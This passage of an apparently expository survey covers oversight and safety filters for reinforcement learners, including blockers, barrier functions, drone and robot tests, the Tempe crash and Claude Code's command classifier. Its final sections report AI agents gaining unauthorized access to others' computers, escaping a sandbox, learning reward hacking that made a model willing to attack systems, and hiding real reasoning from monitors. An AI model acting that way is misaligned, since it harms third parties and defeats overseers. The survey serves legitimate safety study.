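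These learners caused far fewer catastrophes than learners without oversight, but the rate did not appear to be approaching zero in any of the games. They also learned more slowly than the blocked learners and earned much less reward, so blocking did not hinder learning in these games.

The continuing catastrophes in Pong had two plausible causes. A3C samples actions from the probabilities its network assigns, so it could occasionally pick a bad action by chance. Or the network could be losing what it had learned about the forbidden zone. To find out which, Saunders and colleagues counted how often a learner with a blocker attempted to enter the zone when they removed the randomness, stopped the network from learning further, or did both.

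| How the learner chose its actions | Was the network still learning? | Attempts per 100 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| At random, by probability | Yes | 1.2 |
| Always the most probable action | Yes | 7.9 |
| At random, by probability | No | 0.3 |
| Always the most probable action | No | 0 |

Removing the randomness alone increased the attempts, while stopping the learning reduced them with or without randomness. The main cause was therefore catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old knowledge as it learns new things. A learner that has mastered Pong hardly ever enters the forbidden zone, so its recent experience contains few examples of the penalty. Even after the learner had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 0.3. Each time it forgot the penalty, a learner without a blocker had to cause another catastrophe to relearn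 it.

A learner that passes a safety test can therefore become dangerous again, so the blocker has to stay while the learner is still learning. The case for keeping the blocker is weaker once learning has stopped. The last learner in the table attempted no catastrophes, though only in a game that did not change.

### The cost of the overseer's time

Saunders and colleagues estimate the overseer's time with a simple formula:

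C = t × ρ × N

Here t is the time needed to judge one observation, ρ is the number of observations for each one that contains an attempted catastrophe, and N is the number of attempted catastrophes needed to train the blocker. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, so

C = 0.8 × 166 × 120 ≈ 15,900 seconds

or about 4.4 hours.

The ratio ρ was low because an untrained learner wanders into the forbidden zone all the time. After about 200,000 frames, it has learned to avoid the zone, and ρ rises to around 100,000. If the learner had been that careful from the start, perhaps because it had already trained in a similar game, the overseer would have needed

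C = 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9,600,000 seconds

which is about 110 days without a break, to teach the blocker one very simple rule. A safer learner therefore makes the blocker harder to train. An algorithm that learns from less experience can have the same effect, since it stops attempting catastrophes sooner.

This problem came up in Space Invaders. The learner starts on the left of the screen. Once the overseer had stopped it from shooting the left-hand barrier, it stayed to the left of that barrier, so it never went under the other two. Saunders and colleagues estimated that it would take 70 hours to collect enough examples of the learner shooting at all three barriers. They solved this by starting some episodes in the centre or on the right. A designer can also start a real machine close to danger, but then has to rely on the overseer to block every dangerous action.

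Other games would take much longer. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores many rooms and can die by walking off a ledge. Saunders and colleagues estimated that the algorithms of 2017 might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge, which would take an overseer at least a year. At 0.8 seconds per frame, it would take about two and a half years. They concluded that their scheme would not scale to such games, let alone to more varied environments. Later algorithms may explore much faster, but a person still needs time to judge each observation.

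The formula also covers only training the blocker, and testing it could take longer. If a blocker catches all of 120 new catastrophes, its true miss rate could still be as high as 2.5%, at 95% confidence. To show that it misses fewer than one in a thousand, it would have to catch about 3,000 in a row. With the figures for Pong, collecting that many would take about 110 hours with an untrained learner and more than seven years with a careful one. The result would still apply only to a learner that keeps attempting the same kinds of catastrophe, which the learner in Road Runner did not.

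### Saving labour with a learned model

In *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019) tried to reduce the overseer's work by using a learner that needs less experience. It first learns a model that predicts the result of each action. A simple planner uses these predictions to compare random sequences of actions and carries out the first action of the best one. The most successful attempts serve as a starting point for REINFORCE, an ordinary algorithm that works without a model. A person blocks dangerous actions for at most the first 1,000 steps, after which a blocker takes over.

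The experiments used two environments. One was a 4 × 4 grid with fire in some cells, and the other was Island Navigation, an image-based grid world in which the learner has to stay out of the water. The table shows how well blockers for Island Navigation did on test data. Precision is the share of blocked actions that were dangerous, and recall is the share of dangerous actions that the blocker caught.

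| Steps labelled by a person | With the learned model: precision, recall | Without it: precision, recall |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 69%, 100% | 53%, 98% |
| 750 | 80%, 92% | 52%, 100% |
| 1,000 | 81%, 100% | 70%, 96% |
| 2,000 | 100%, 100% | 78%, 100% |

High recall is of little use if the blocker also stops many safe actions. The blocker trained on 750 steps without the model caught every dangerous action, but almost half of the actions it stopped were safe. With the model, precision and recall both reached 100% after 2,000 steps. Prakash and colleagues think this is because planning gave the blocker a better range of examples to learn from.

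The main comparison used blockers trained on only 1,000 steps, to make differences between the learners easier to see. The next table shows how many catastrophes each learner caused in 1,200 episodes.

| Learner | 4 × 4 grid | Island Navigation |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 162 | 188 |
| REINFORCE with a blocker | 54 | 157 |
| Learned model, then REINFORCE | 49 | 100 |
| Learned model, then REINFORCE, with a blocker | 7 | 22 |

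The learned model prevented at least as many catastrophes as the blocker did, probably because the learner spent less time exploring aimlessly. The two worked best together, but they did not prevent every catastrophe, even in the grid with 16 cells and four actions. That grid has only 64 combinations of cell and action, so a person could have listed the dangerous ones in a few minutes.

In Island Navigation, the blocker trained on 1,000 steps caught every dangerous action in the test data, but the learner still entered the water 22 times. The test data probably did not include all the situations that the learner reached later. The same weakness appeared in Road Runner, but Island Navigation is a much simpler world and has no reward for dying.

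### Looking ahead to distant dangers

*Look Before You Leap* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) also used a learned model, but to prevent catastrophes that a last-moment correction cannot avert. In one task, a puck with a top speed of 0.025 units per step must reach a target without entering a forbidden area. In the easy version, the puck can change its speed by 0.025 in one step, so it can stop immediately. In the hard version, it can change its speed by only 0.002 per step, so it needs about 13 steps to stop from top speed. A blocker that judges only the next action will let it slide into the forbidden area.

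Before each action, the program predicts where the learner's current policy will lead over the next few steps. It then calculates

p = max B(sₖ)

where sₖ is the predicted state k steps ahead, B is the danger score from the blocker, and the maximum runs over the steps in the prediction. To reduce errors, the program averages the score over four blockers and four learned models. If p is above the threshold, a planner chooses a different action, one that should both keep the puck away from danger and bring it closer to the target.

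The overseer's task is simpler in this scheme because someone only has to mark the obstacle as unsafe, and the learned model determines how early the puck has to brake. Xu and colleagues put the time per label at about 0.1 seconds, compared with 0.8 in Pong. But oversight still took about three hours each for the puck and a robot arm, and about five hours for a four-legged walking robot, all simulated. At 0.1 seconds per label, that is between 108,000 and 180,000 labels, so each label took less time but the blockers needed many more of them. Xu and colleagues had already reduced the number by starting some episodes near the obstacle and hiding the penalty for hitting it, so that the learner would not learn to avoid it too soon.

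A version of Saunders and colleagues' scheme worked well in the easy puck task but failed to protect the learner in the other four tasks, where last-moment corrections came too late. Looking ahead reduced catastrophes in all five tasks. Xu and colleagues report that the total was almost zero in the puck tasks, but they do not claim this for the arm or the walking robot.

The method works only if the program looks far enough ahead, so the designer has to know roughly how early each danger becomes unavoidable. Looking further ahead than that made little difference. The learned model also has to be accurate, and the program first trains it on a batch of unchecked random actions. With a real robot, a person would have to watch during this stage.

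These experiments also support the earlier finding about forgetting. A learner without a blocker kept causing catastrophes after its performance levelled off. Xu and colleagues therefore stored safe and unsafe experiences in separate memories, so that training would keep including unsafe examples. They credit this with a large drop in catastrophes even where the blocker acted too late to help. Separate memories make forgetting less of a problem, but a blocker is still needed.

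### Trained models as overseers

More recent systems try to save labour by giving part of the overseer's job to a trained model. *Large Language Model guided Deep Reinforcement Learning for Decision Making in Autonomous Driving* (2024) uses a language model as the expert for a driving program. The action carried out is

a = (1 − I₁I₂) a_L + I₁I₂ a_E

where a_L is the learner's action and a_E the language model's. I₁ is 1 if the learner's action is hazardous, I₂ is 1 if the system permits an intervention, and both are otherwise 0. The language model can therefore replace only those hazards that I₁ registers. It also steps in only during training, so the finished driver works without its protection.

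In *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025), a person provides the corrections, but a trained model determines when to request them. After about 5,000 steps, its learner departed from the expert's choice in safety-critical states about as often as a learner that a person watched all the time. The model requested help more reliably than rules based on a fixed level of uncertainty, which often failed to do so when safety was at risk. A missed request is as serious as a missed block, because the person does not know that anything needs correcting. Saunders and colleagues therefore argued that a program of this kind must never overlook a new danger.

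Trained models have also taken over most interventions in some robot experiments. The model in Deng, Gao and colleagues' *UniIntervene* (2026) intervenes when the robot stops making progress. Its successor in Lin, Deng and colleagues' *UniIntervene++* (2026) reduced the human intervention rate to 0.77%, with a person still available for emergencies. This rate measures the person's workload, not how many dangers the model missed. The survey *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) concludes that neither human operators nor trained models have been shown to detect every unsafe state.

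Researchers sometimes simulate human overseers to avoid the cost of real ones, but this can give misleading results. *Q-OIL* (2026) found that people tend to intervene when a robot seems to be making slow progress and that their corrections are not optimal. A simulated overseer that intervenes at the right moment with an ideal correction would therefore make a method look better than it is.

The most detailed recent figures on missed dangers come from Claude Code, Anthropic's program that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. It doesn't learn by trial and error while it works, but the blocking is similar. It originally asked the user to approve risky commands. In its "auto mode", a classifier based on a language model decides instead, following written rules about what to block, so nobody has to label thousands of examples to train it.

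Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for the classifier's two stages. The first is a quick check that is biased towards blocking. The second examines only the commands that the first flagged, and can allow them.

| | Safe commands blocked | Dangerous commands missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but lets more dangerous commands through. The 17% figure comes from only 52 real cases, so the true rate could be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. Anthropic withholds the program's explanations from the classifier because a persuasive one might lead it to approve a bad command. This removes one way for an agent to get past its blocker, although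 the learner in Road Runner found a gap without giving any explanations.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the classifier with people. The company hired 1,053 testers for a coding task and, partway through, replaced the command in one approval request with a clearly dangerous one. The testers blocked 143 of these commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

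These are a company's figures about its own product. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than someone with files to lose. But the decline over a session is a problem for any scheme that relies on a person to catch rare dangers among thousands of harmless actions. Adding the testers to the classifier would have helped very little, because they caught only six commands that it missed, and 110 got past both.

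## Tests on robots and vehicles

A water tank can be modelled as a game with 602 states, but a car's position and speed vary continuously, and its momentum limits how much a single action can change its motion. Control engineers have developed their own shields, called safety filters, for such machines. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) show in *The Safety Filter* that the main types work the same way. Each relies on a fallback policy that could keep the machine safe, and blocks or changes any action after which the fallback might no longer work.

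### Braking distance

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second and its brakes can slow it by 5 metres per second squared. It needs four seconds to stop, and in that time it covers

v² / 2b = 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres

where v is the speed and b the braking rate. If a command takes half a second to reach the brakes, the car covers another 10 metres first, so it needs 50 metres in all. A filter that ignores this delay and commands full braking 40 metres from a wall will start to slow the car at 30 metres, and the car will hit the wall at 10 metres per second.

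Braking distance grows with the square of speed, while the distance travelled during the delay grows only linearly. A delivery robot moving at 1 metre per second with the same brakes and delay stops within 0.6 metres, and it covers most of that distance during the delay. A test at walking pace is therefore weak evidence of how well a car would stop.

### Barrier functions

A filter could leave the driver alone until the last possible moment and then brake fully. A control barrier function gives a gentler rule. It is a function h that measures the safety margin, and the machine is safe as long as h is at least zero. For the car (without the delay), a suitable margin is the distance x to the wall minus the braking distance:

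h = x − v² / 2b

Guerrier, Fouad and Beltrame (2024), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning*, explain that forbidding the margin to shrink at all would be safe but too restrictive. The usual condition lets it shrink, but only in proportion to what is left of it:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant that the designer picks. With α = 0.5 per second, the margin takes at least 1.4 seconds to halve, then at least as long to halve again, so it never falls below zero.

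For the car, the condition becomes a limit on the acceleration a:

a ≤ b (αh / v − 1)

| Distance to the wall | Margin h | Highest acceleration allowed at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 120 m | 80 m | 5 m/s² |
| 80 m | 40 m | 0 |
| 60 m | 20 m | −2.5 m/s² |
| 40 m | 0 | −5 m/s² |

If the learner proposes an acceleration below the limit, the filter does not change it. Otherwise, the filter substitutes the closest acceleration that meets the limit. In machines with several motors, a computer finds the closest acceptable command by solving a quadratic program, a type of optimisation problem, many times a second. This works because, in the usual models, the condition is linear in the command.

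Finding a valid h is the difficult part. The distance to the wall alone would not work, because it shrinks at the car's current speed whatever the brakes are doing, so close to the wall no command could satisfy the condition. The formula for braking distance solves this problem for the car, but no such formula exists for a walking robot. Guerrier and colleagues list this as a main limitation, along with the need for a model of the machine and its surroundings. Designers also often do not know how much larger the safe region could be.

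### Reachable sets

Reachability analysis computes the largest safe region instead of relying on a designer to guess one. It treats safety as a game between the controller and a disturbance, which Hsu and colleagues define broadly enough to include wind, motor wear and errors in the model. Let g(s) be the distance from state s to the nearest failure, counted as negative if s is itself a failure, and let f(s, u, d) be the next state after command u and disturbance d. Working backwards from a final step H, at which V_H(s) = g(s), the program calculates

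Vₖ(s) = min { g(s), max min Vₖ₊₁(f(s, u, d)) }

where the maximum runs over the commands and the minimum inside it over the disturbances. The result is the closest the machine will come to failure if the controller does its best and the disturbance does its worst. When further steps no longer change the values, the states where V is at least zero form the largest safe region. This is the same kind of backward calculation that produces a winning region in a finite game, except that it records a distance for each state instead of only "won" or "lost".

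The program usually stores V on a grid. With 100 grid points per variable, two variables require 10,000 values and six require a trillion. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about six continuous variables, which is enough for a drone's position and velocity but not its tilt or rotation.

The designer also has to set a bound on the disturbance. If the car's brakes might deliver anything from 3.5 to 5 metres per second squared, the filter has to use the lower figure and reserve 57 metres for stopping instead of 40. A wide bound can leave the machine almost no room to move, but a narrow one may not cover every disturbance that occurs. The behaviour of other people is especially hard to bound. Hsu and colleagues recall prototype self-driving cars that could not find a provably safe gap on a moderately busy highway and took the off-ramp instead.

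### The backup controller

For machines with too many variables for a grid, a filter can use a backup controller and check during operation that the backup would still work. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) states two requirements. The backup must keep the machine in a small set of safe final states forever once the machine is there. It must also bring the machine into that set from a surrounding region within a fixed time, without passing through danger. For a car on an empty road, the backup can be full braking, and the final states can be those in which the car stands still.

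Model predictive shielding, the simplest of the three filters that Kim and colleagues compare, simulates one step of the learner's action followed by the backup. Suppose it checks every 0.2 seconds and the learner proposes to accelerate at 2 metres per second squared. One step takes the car 4 metres forward and raises its speed to 20.4 metres per second, from which it needs another 41.6 metres to stop. The filter therefore allows the action if the wall is 46 metres away and brakes if it is 45 metres away. If a check fails, the backup plan from the previous check is still available, so by induction the car can always stop.

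This rule can block safe actions. Suppose the obstacle is a parked car 41 metres ahead and the learner is about to change lanes. After one more step the learner's car could no longer stop in its own lane, so the filter brakes. A second filter, gatekeeper, looks for the longest part of the learner's plan after which the backup would still work. It might find that in three seconds the car will be in the free lane with enough room to stop, and let the learner continue. Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper lets the learner act in every state where model predictive shielding does, and possibly in more. But once the car is too close to stop, its safety depends on the lane change going as predicted.

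The third filter, the backup control barrier function, uses the backup only to calculate the margin. It then makes the smallest change to the learner's command that keeps the margin from shrinking too fast. Kim and colleagues compared all three filters only in simulation.

Basic model predictive shielding assumes an exact model. A more robust version simulates every outcome the disturbance bound allows and requires the backup to work in all of them. Hsu and colleagues also prove that braking is a good enough backup for exploring an unmapped building if unseen space counts as an obstacle and nothing moves, the same conditions as in Corsi and colleagues' method. With the car's brakes and delay, a sensor range of 30 metres would limit its speed to 15 metres per second.

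Some designers instead train a neural network to estimate the risk. This can work on machines too complicated for the other methods, but Hsu and colleagues warn that such filters don't guarantee safety by default. They describe a compromise in which a trained network supplies the backup and the filter simulates its consequences before relying on it. The network can then be wrong about what is safe without causing an accident, as long as the simulation covers what the real machine can do.

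### A drone learning to fly

Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, tested a reachability filter on real quadrotors, small helicopters with four rotors. The drone had to follow a changing target height without touching the floor or rising above 2.8 metres. A separate controller on board kept it level, so the learner controlled only vertical flight. The model had two variables, height x₁ and vertical speed x₂:

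dx₁/dt = x₂

dx₂/dt = k u + g + k₀ + d(x)

Here u is the motor command, g is gravity, and d is everything the model leaves out. Fisac and colleagues found the constants k and k₀ by putting the drone on a scale, running the motors, and recording how much the reading dropped.

The first flight started in mid-air with all the learner's parameters set to zero, so the learner switched the motors off and the drone fell. At the edge of the safe region, the filter took over, applied full thrust and stopped the fall just above the floor. The drone hovered there while control switched rapidly between the filter and the learner. After about 40 seconds the learner managed to climb, and after about 60 it was roughly following the target, repeatedly descending to 10 centimetres above the floor. The drone never crashed. The filter assumed that forces missing from the model could change the acceleration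 by up to 1.5 metres per second squared in either direction.

The interventions slowed learning at first because the algorithm was on-policy and learned little from moments when the filter was in control. Hsu and colleagues describe related work that added the safety value V to the learner's reward, which led to fewer interventions and better learning.

In the second flight, the filter replaced its fixed bound on d with one estimated from measurements. The estimate came from a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives a range for an unknown function at each point. Ten seconds of data produced a safe region that was too large. The filter prevented an accident because it also checked how far it could trust its own model. It let the learner act only if

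V(x) > 0 and λ(x) > λ₀

where λ(x) is the probability, given all measurements so far, that the true disturbance lies within the assumed bound. As the drone descended, the measured forces came close to the edge of the bound, λ fell below the threshold, and the filter made the drone climb. After 20 seconds of data it computed a better region, larger than the original cautious one, and the drone could fly low again.

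The third experiment added a disturbance that the model did not include. After about 45 seconds, a fan on the floor started to blow at a lighter drone from the side. The air pushed the drone sideways, and the on-board controller used some of the motors' power to hold it steady, which disturbed the vertical motion. With the confidence check, the filter detected the mismatch and kept the drone out of the disturbed air for the rest of the flight. Without the check, but with an otherwise identical filter, the drone struck the ground repeatedly, even though the filter's assumed bound of 2 metres per second squared had been ample before the fan came on.

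This test is direct evidence of what happens when a shield's assumptions fail on a real machine. The discrete shield of Alshiekh and colleagues stops blocking when its model fails, whereas this filter retreats to where the model has worked. The drone could retreat because the fan affected only the air near the floor. If there had been wind throughout the room, it would have had nowhere to retreat to. The drone also ran the faster of the two checks that Fisac and colleagues propose, and the guarantee for that check covers only the immediate future.

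The evidence is also limited. Fisac and colleagues show one flight for each setting and do not say how often they repeated each one. Even if the three flights without a collision counted as trials of the same system, the true accident rate could be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. The flights took place in a room where cameras tracked the drone's exact position, and a laptop did the safety calculations.

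### Takeovers in driving simulators

When nobody can specify a model or a safety margin, a person can watch the machine and take over when needed. Much of the early work on this approach used simulated driving. *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization* (2021) and a 2022 paper by Li, Peng and Zhou on human-AI copilot optimisation developed ways to learn to drive from an expert's takeovers. The few early tests on real vehicles used simple tasks, such as driving along a straight road or taking a small racing robot round a rectangular track.

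Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, compared several of these methods in a simulator before moving to real robots. In place of a human expert, they used a trained program that took over whenever its own policy gave the learner's action a probability below 0.05. After 40,000 steps, ordinary reinforcement learning had learned almost nothing useful, while all the methods that learned from takeovers had made progress. Their new method completed more drives than copilot optimisation and needed fewer takeovers.

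The simulated expert reached its destination on only about 80% of drives and crashed on about 10%, so its takeovers did not make training safe. The comparison is therefore better evidence of how fast the methods learn than of how much harm they avoid.

### Seven minutes with a joystick

Peng and colleagues then tested their method on a four-wheeled delivery robot and a four-legged robot. Both started with no training and no reward function. Five times a second, each robot computed a speed and a turning rate, which a person could override with a joystick.

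From each takeover, the robot's value network learns to give the person's action a value of +1 and the rejected action a value of −1. An update similar to Q-learning, but without rewards, then spreads these values to earlier steps, so the robot can learn to avoid situations that lead to takeovers. Another training term pulls the robot's actions towards the person's.

Each task took 2,000 steps, or about seven minutes of supervision; with pauses for the equipment, it took about 15 minutes. In one task, the delivery robot had to drive along a corridor 20 metres long and 2.5 metres wide, using only colour and depth images, without hitting obstacles or people. In the other, both robots had to follow a person across an empty car park at a distance of about 4 metres. Peng and colleagues compared the results with those of a robot that only copied a similar amount of human driving. Each figure in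 the table comes from 20 trials without human help.

| Test | Copying a person | Learning from takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor: drive straight | 25% | 100% |
| Corridor: pass fixed obstacles | 50% | 85% |
| Corridor: pass a walking person | 45% | 90% |
| Corridor: emergency stop | 60% | 100% |
| Following, wheeled robot: sudden stop | 45% | 85% |
| Following, four-legged robot: sudden stop | 80% | 100% |
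| Following, four-legged robot: sharp turn | 0% | 100% |

The last row shows why takeovers help. A person who drives well hardly ever loses sight of the target, so a robot that copies such driving has no examples of how to find it again. A robot that drives itself does lose the target, and the person then takes over and demonstrates the recovery. The training did not include the sharp turn itself.

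These results are impressive for seven minutes of work, but they do not establish that the systems are safe. Twenty successes in 20 trials are consistent with a true failure rate of up to 14%. The delivery robot failed at 3 of 20 fixed obstacles, and a failure could mean a collision or getting stuck. Peng and colleagues do not report how many people held the joystick or how many collisions happened during training, when the person was there to prevent them.

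### Takeovers of a robot arm

Robot arms often need more human help because they have to succeed at a delicate task before they receive any reward. In HIL-SERL, a widely used method that Luo, Xu and colleagues published in 2025, an operator corrects the arm during reinforcement learning. Lin and colleagues compared HIL-SERL with UniIntervene++ and two other methods on five tasks with one robot arm. The tasks were moving a ring, inserting a tube, inserting a USB plug, wiping a whiteboard and folding a towel.

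UniIntervene++ gives most of the operator's work to two programs. One steers the arm back to the path of a successful demonstration. The other is task-specific code that moves the arm and opens or closes the gripper based on its estimates of where the objects are. A scheduler learns when to use each program and when to let the learner act. Each call to a program incurs a small penalty, and the scheduler must periodically let the learner act without help so that its current performance can be measured.

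| Method | Success after training | Training steps under human control |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 83.67% | 54.03% |
| AutoSERL (guided by one demonstration) | 73.67% | 14.29% |
| UniIntervene | 83.67% | 18.84% |
| UniIntervene++ | 89.67% | 0.77% |

The success rates are averages over 300 test episodes, 60 for each task, so HIL-SERL succeeded 251 times and UniIntervene++ 269 times, a fairly modest difference. The difference in human control is much larger. Training with UniIntervene++ took from 29 minutes for the USB plug to 131 minutes for the ring. If HIL-SERL trained for equally long, its operator controlled the arm for about 15 minutes with the plug and 51 with the ring. The operator of UniIntervene++ controlled it for less than half a minute on either task.

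But with UniIntervene++, a program or a person controlled the arm in 56% of training steps, slightly more than the human share under HIL-SERL. The programs took over the operator's work without reducing it, and someone had to write the task code beforehand. The 0.77% also leaves out the time the operator spent watching.

As the learner improved on the ring task, its share of control rose from 36% to 91%. When Lin and colleagues removed the task code on two tasks, the final success rate was zero on both, the same as with no help. Without the program that returns the arm to the demonstrated path, it was about 50%. In one attempt with AutoSERL, the gripper closed without grasping the ring, and the arm then followed the correct path to the goal. The useful help here was to open the gripper and try again, which has little to do with safety.

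### Faster learning and avoided harm

An intervention rate includes both the times a person takes over because a robot is about to hit someone and the times they take over because it is wasting time. The rate can fall because the learner has become safer, a program now intervenes instead of the person, or the person has stopped paying attention. To measure avoided harm, researchers need to count accidents during training, ideally with and without the person or filter.

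| Test | Human control | Collisions during learning |
|---|---|---|
| Drone with filter and confidence check | None needed | None in the flights shown |
| Drone with filter only, fan on | None | Repeated strikes on the ground |
| Mobile robots | About 7 minutes of supervision per task | Not reported |
| Arm, HIL-SERL | 54% of steps | Not reported |
| Arm, UniIntervene++ | 0.77% of steps | Not reported |

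Saunders and colleagues counted every catastrophe in their Atari games, which was easy because the games registered them. On a real robot, someone has to decide whether a scrape, a dropped plug or a hard push against the table counts as a catastrophe, and record those that do. Lin and colleagues say that most human takeovers with UniIntervene++ came early in training, when the learner could enter unsafe states. This suggests that the operator prevented some damage, but it doesn't show how much.

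A filter normally stays in place after training, but the mobile robots drove without a supervisor in their tests, so their safety depended entirely on what they had learned.

### Delay, sensor error and wear

Peng and colleagues write that few researchers had tried such methods outside simulators because of noisy sensors, delay in remote control and the complexity of real scenes. Their robots worked despite all three problems, but at low speed. With decisions every 0.2 seconds, a robot moving at 1 metre per second travels 20 centimetres between decisions, while a car at 20 metres per second travels 4 metres. A person's reaction time adds to this distance, so a takeover that is early enough for a delivery robot may come too late for a car.

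Sensor error affected the robots in ways that a simple simulator would probably not have shown. The robot that copied human driving sometimes made unnecessary emergency stops. Peng and colleagues suspect that it had learned to respond to irrelevant details of the image, which can change with the lighting. The drone's filter avoided such problems because tracking cameras in the room supplied the drone's position. Outdoors, the drone would have to estimate its height from its own sensors, and an error of 10 centimetres would make the filter useless when the drone was flying 10 centimetres above the ground.

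Wear takes longer to appear than any of these experiments lasted. If a car's maximum braking deceleration falls from 5 to 4 metres per second squared, its stopping distance grows from 40 metres to 50, and a filter still set for 5 will act too late. The drone's filter could detect such a mismatch, but its model treats the unknown force as a fixed function of height and speed. As the motors aged, old measurements would gradually become misleading, and the filter would have to discard them at the right rate, which a few minutes of flying cannot test.

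The tasks were also narrow. The drone moved only up and down, the delivery robot drove along one corridor, a robot followed people across an empty car park, and the arm worked on five tasks chosen in advance. Each robot learned one task at a time, with people nearby who knew an experiment was in progress.

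## Why shields and experts are often unavailable in practice

Shielded learning has seen little use outside research. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (November 2025) traces it from computer games to robotics and autonomous driving, and calls the recent work in those two fields first steps. Its robotics example is a controller for a flexible robot arm, and its driving example is a planning method for machines that move among people. It describes no product or service that routinely relies on a shield. The shielding software released in June 2026 still came with grid worlds, and Kim and colleagues compared their safety filters only in simulation.

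A shield needs a model that covers what can happen, a specification of the harm to avoid, sensors that measure the safety-relevant state, a safe action available at every moment, and enough computing time. A human overseer can work without a model or a written specification, but must be competent, attentive and fast enough. Two cases from outside the laboratory show how these conditions fail.

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car that Uber was developing struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported on the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The crash is evidence about relying on a person to catch a machine's rare mistakes, but not about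 exploration, because the car was not a reinforcement learner.

The other case does involve reinforcement learning. A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as running a command or opening a web page. Companies train these agents by trial and error on large collections of tasks, and an agent that can reach the internet is exploring the real world. In 2026, agents built by OpenAI and Anthropic gained unauthorized access to other organisations' computers during security tests. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorized activity linked to its agents, according to UA.News' *OpenAI resumes AI training without internet access*. Fortune (2026) reported that both companies have named their reinforcement learning environments, the tasks and scoring programs on which agents train, as a source of the problem.

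### A model that covers what can happen

The Tempe car predicted an object's path from its apparent type. The Safety Board found that the designers had made no provision for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian. Each time it changed its classification, it ignored her earlier positions, so it did not predict that she would continue into the car's lane. A shield proved correct under the same assumptions would still have let the car drive on.

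A more cautious model would allow anyone near the road to step into it at any moment. Suppose a person can reach the car's lane in t seconds and the car brakes at a rate b. Whenever the car is too close to stop, it must be able to get past before the person arrives. This holds at every distance only if the car's speed v satisfies

v ≤ 2bt

A pedestrian one metre from the lane, walking at 1.5 metres per second, can reach it in 0.67 seconds. With a braking deceleration of b = 5 metres per second squared, this limits the car to 6.7 metres per second, or 24 kilometres an hour, even ignoring delay and the length of the car. The shield would slow the car to that speed whenever someone was waiting at a kerb, so designers are tempted to assume that most people stay where they are.

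For software agents, an environment model can omit a flaw in a program. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions OpenAI's disclosure that its models had escaped from a sealed sandbox, an isolated computing environment, through a vulnerability unknown at the time. Any environment model written beforehand would have omitted that escape route.

### A specification of the harm

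An overflowing tank is easy to define, but a harmful command from an agent is harder to define. Whether a command does harm can depend on who owns the computer at the other end and what that person has permitted, and neither fact appears in the command. Anthropic now asks outside testers to state in every prompt which targets, actions and networks are in scope, but even that may not be enough. In one of its incidents, the fictional target of an exercise had the same name as a real website, so a rule such as "touch only the named target" would have been ambiguous.

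Companies also have trouble specifying success. A model may earn a reward without doing the intended task, for example by fooling the program that scores its work, which is called reward hacking. In April 2026, Anthropic froze all changes to its production training environments for about a month. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks, and reinstated them only after repairs.

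These specification errors can waste training time, and an experiment by Anthropic suggests that they can also teach an agent to look for dangerous actions, which makes the work of any shield or overseer harder. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that were open to reward hacking. In simulated tests, the resulting model was willing to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems to complete a task. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less. Another language model simulated the results of every action, so the tests do not show how often such a model would succeed against real systems. Anthropic also doesn't believe that faulty environments are the only cause of its incidents.

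### Sensors that report the safety-relevant state

The Tempe car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car was travelling at about 20 metres per second, so it was then about 110 metres away and could have stopped within 40 metres. But the software labelled her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, so the planning software did not have the state it needed in time.

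The overseer of a language-model agent wants to know what the agent is trying to do and what it is actually connected to. In Anthropic's July incidents, a misconfigured test environment had internet access, although the prompt told the models that they had none. A shield that relied on the same configuration would have classified every network request as harmless.

The main evidence of what an agent is trying to do is its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. Unlike a water gauge, this evidence can become less reliable as the agent learns. If the reward depends on the written reasoning, the agent may learn to write harmless-looking reasoning and hide its real reasoning. Anthropic works hard to avoid such training, but found that a fraction of its runs had included it by accident. OpenAI advises developers to keep the reasoning hidden from automated graders, according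 to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI has also found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable.

### A safe action at every moment

The Tempe car detected that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. It then did nothing for one second because Uber had built in a delay to keep false alarms from causing sudden stops. By then the car could no longer avoid the woman, and in that situation it was designed to sound a warning and slow gradually instead of braking fully. Uber had also switched off the car's factory emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. According to the Board, the car hit her at 39 miles an hour, or about 17 metres per second. If it had braked at 7 metres per second squared as soon as it detected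 the danger, it would have hit her at roughly 8 metres per second (ignoring the time brakes take to act).

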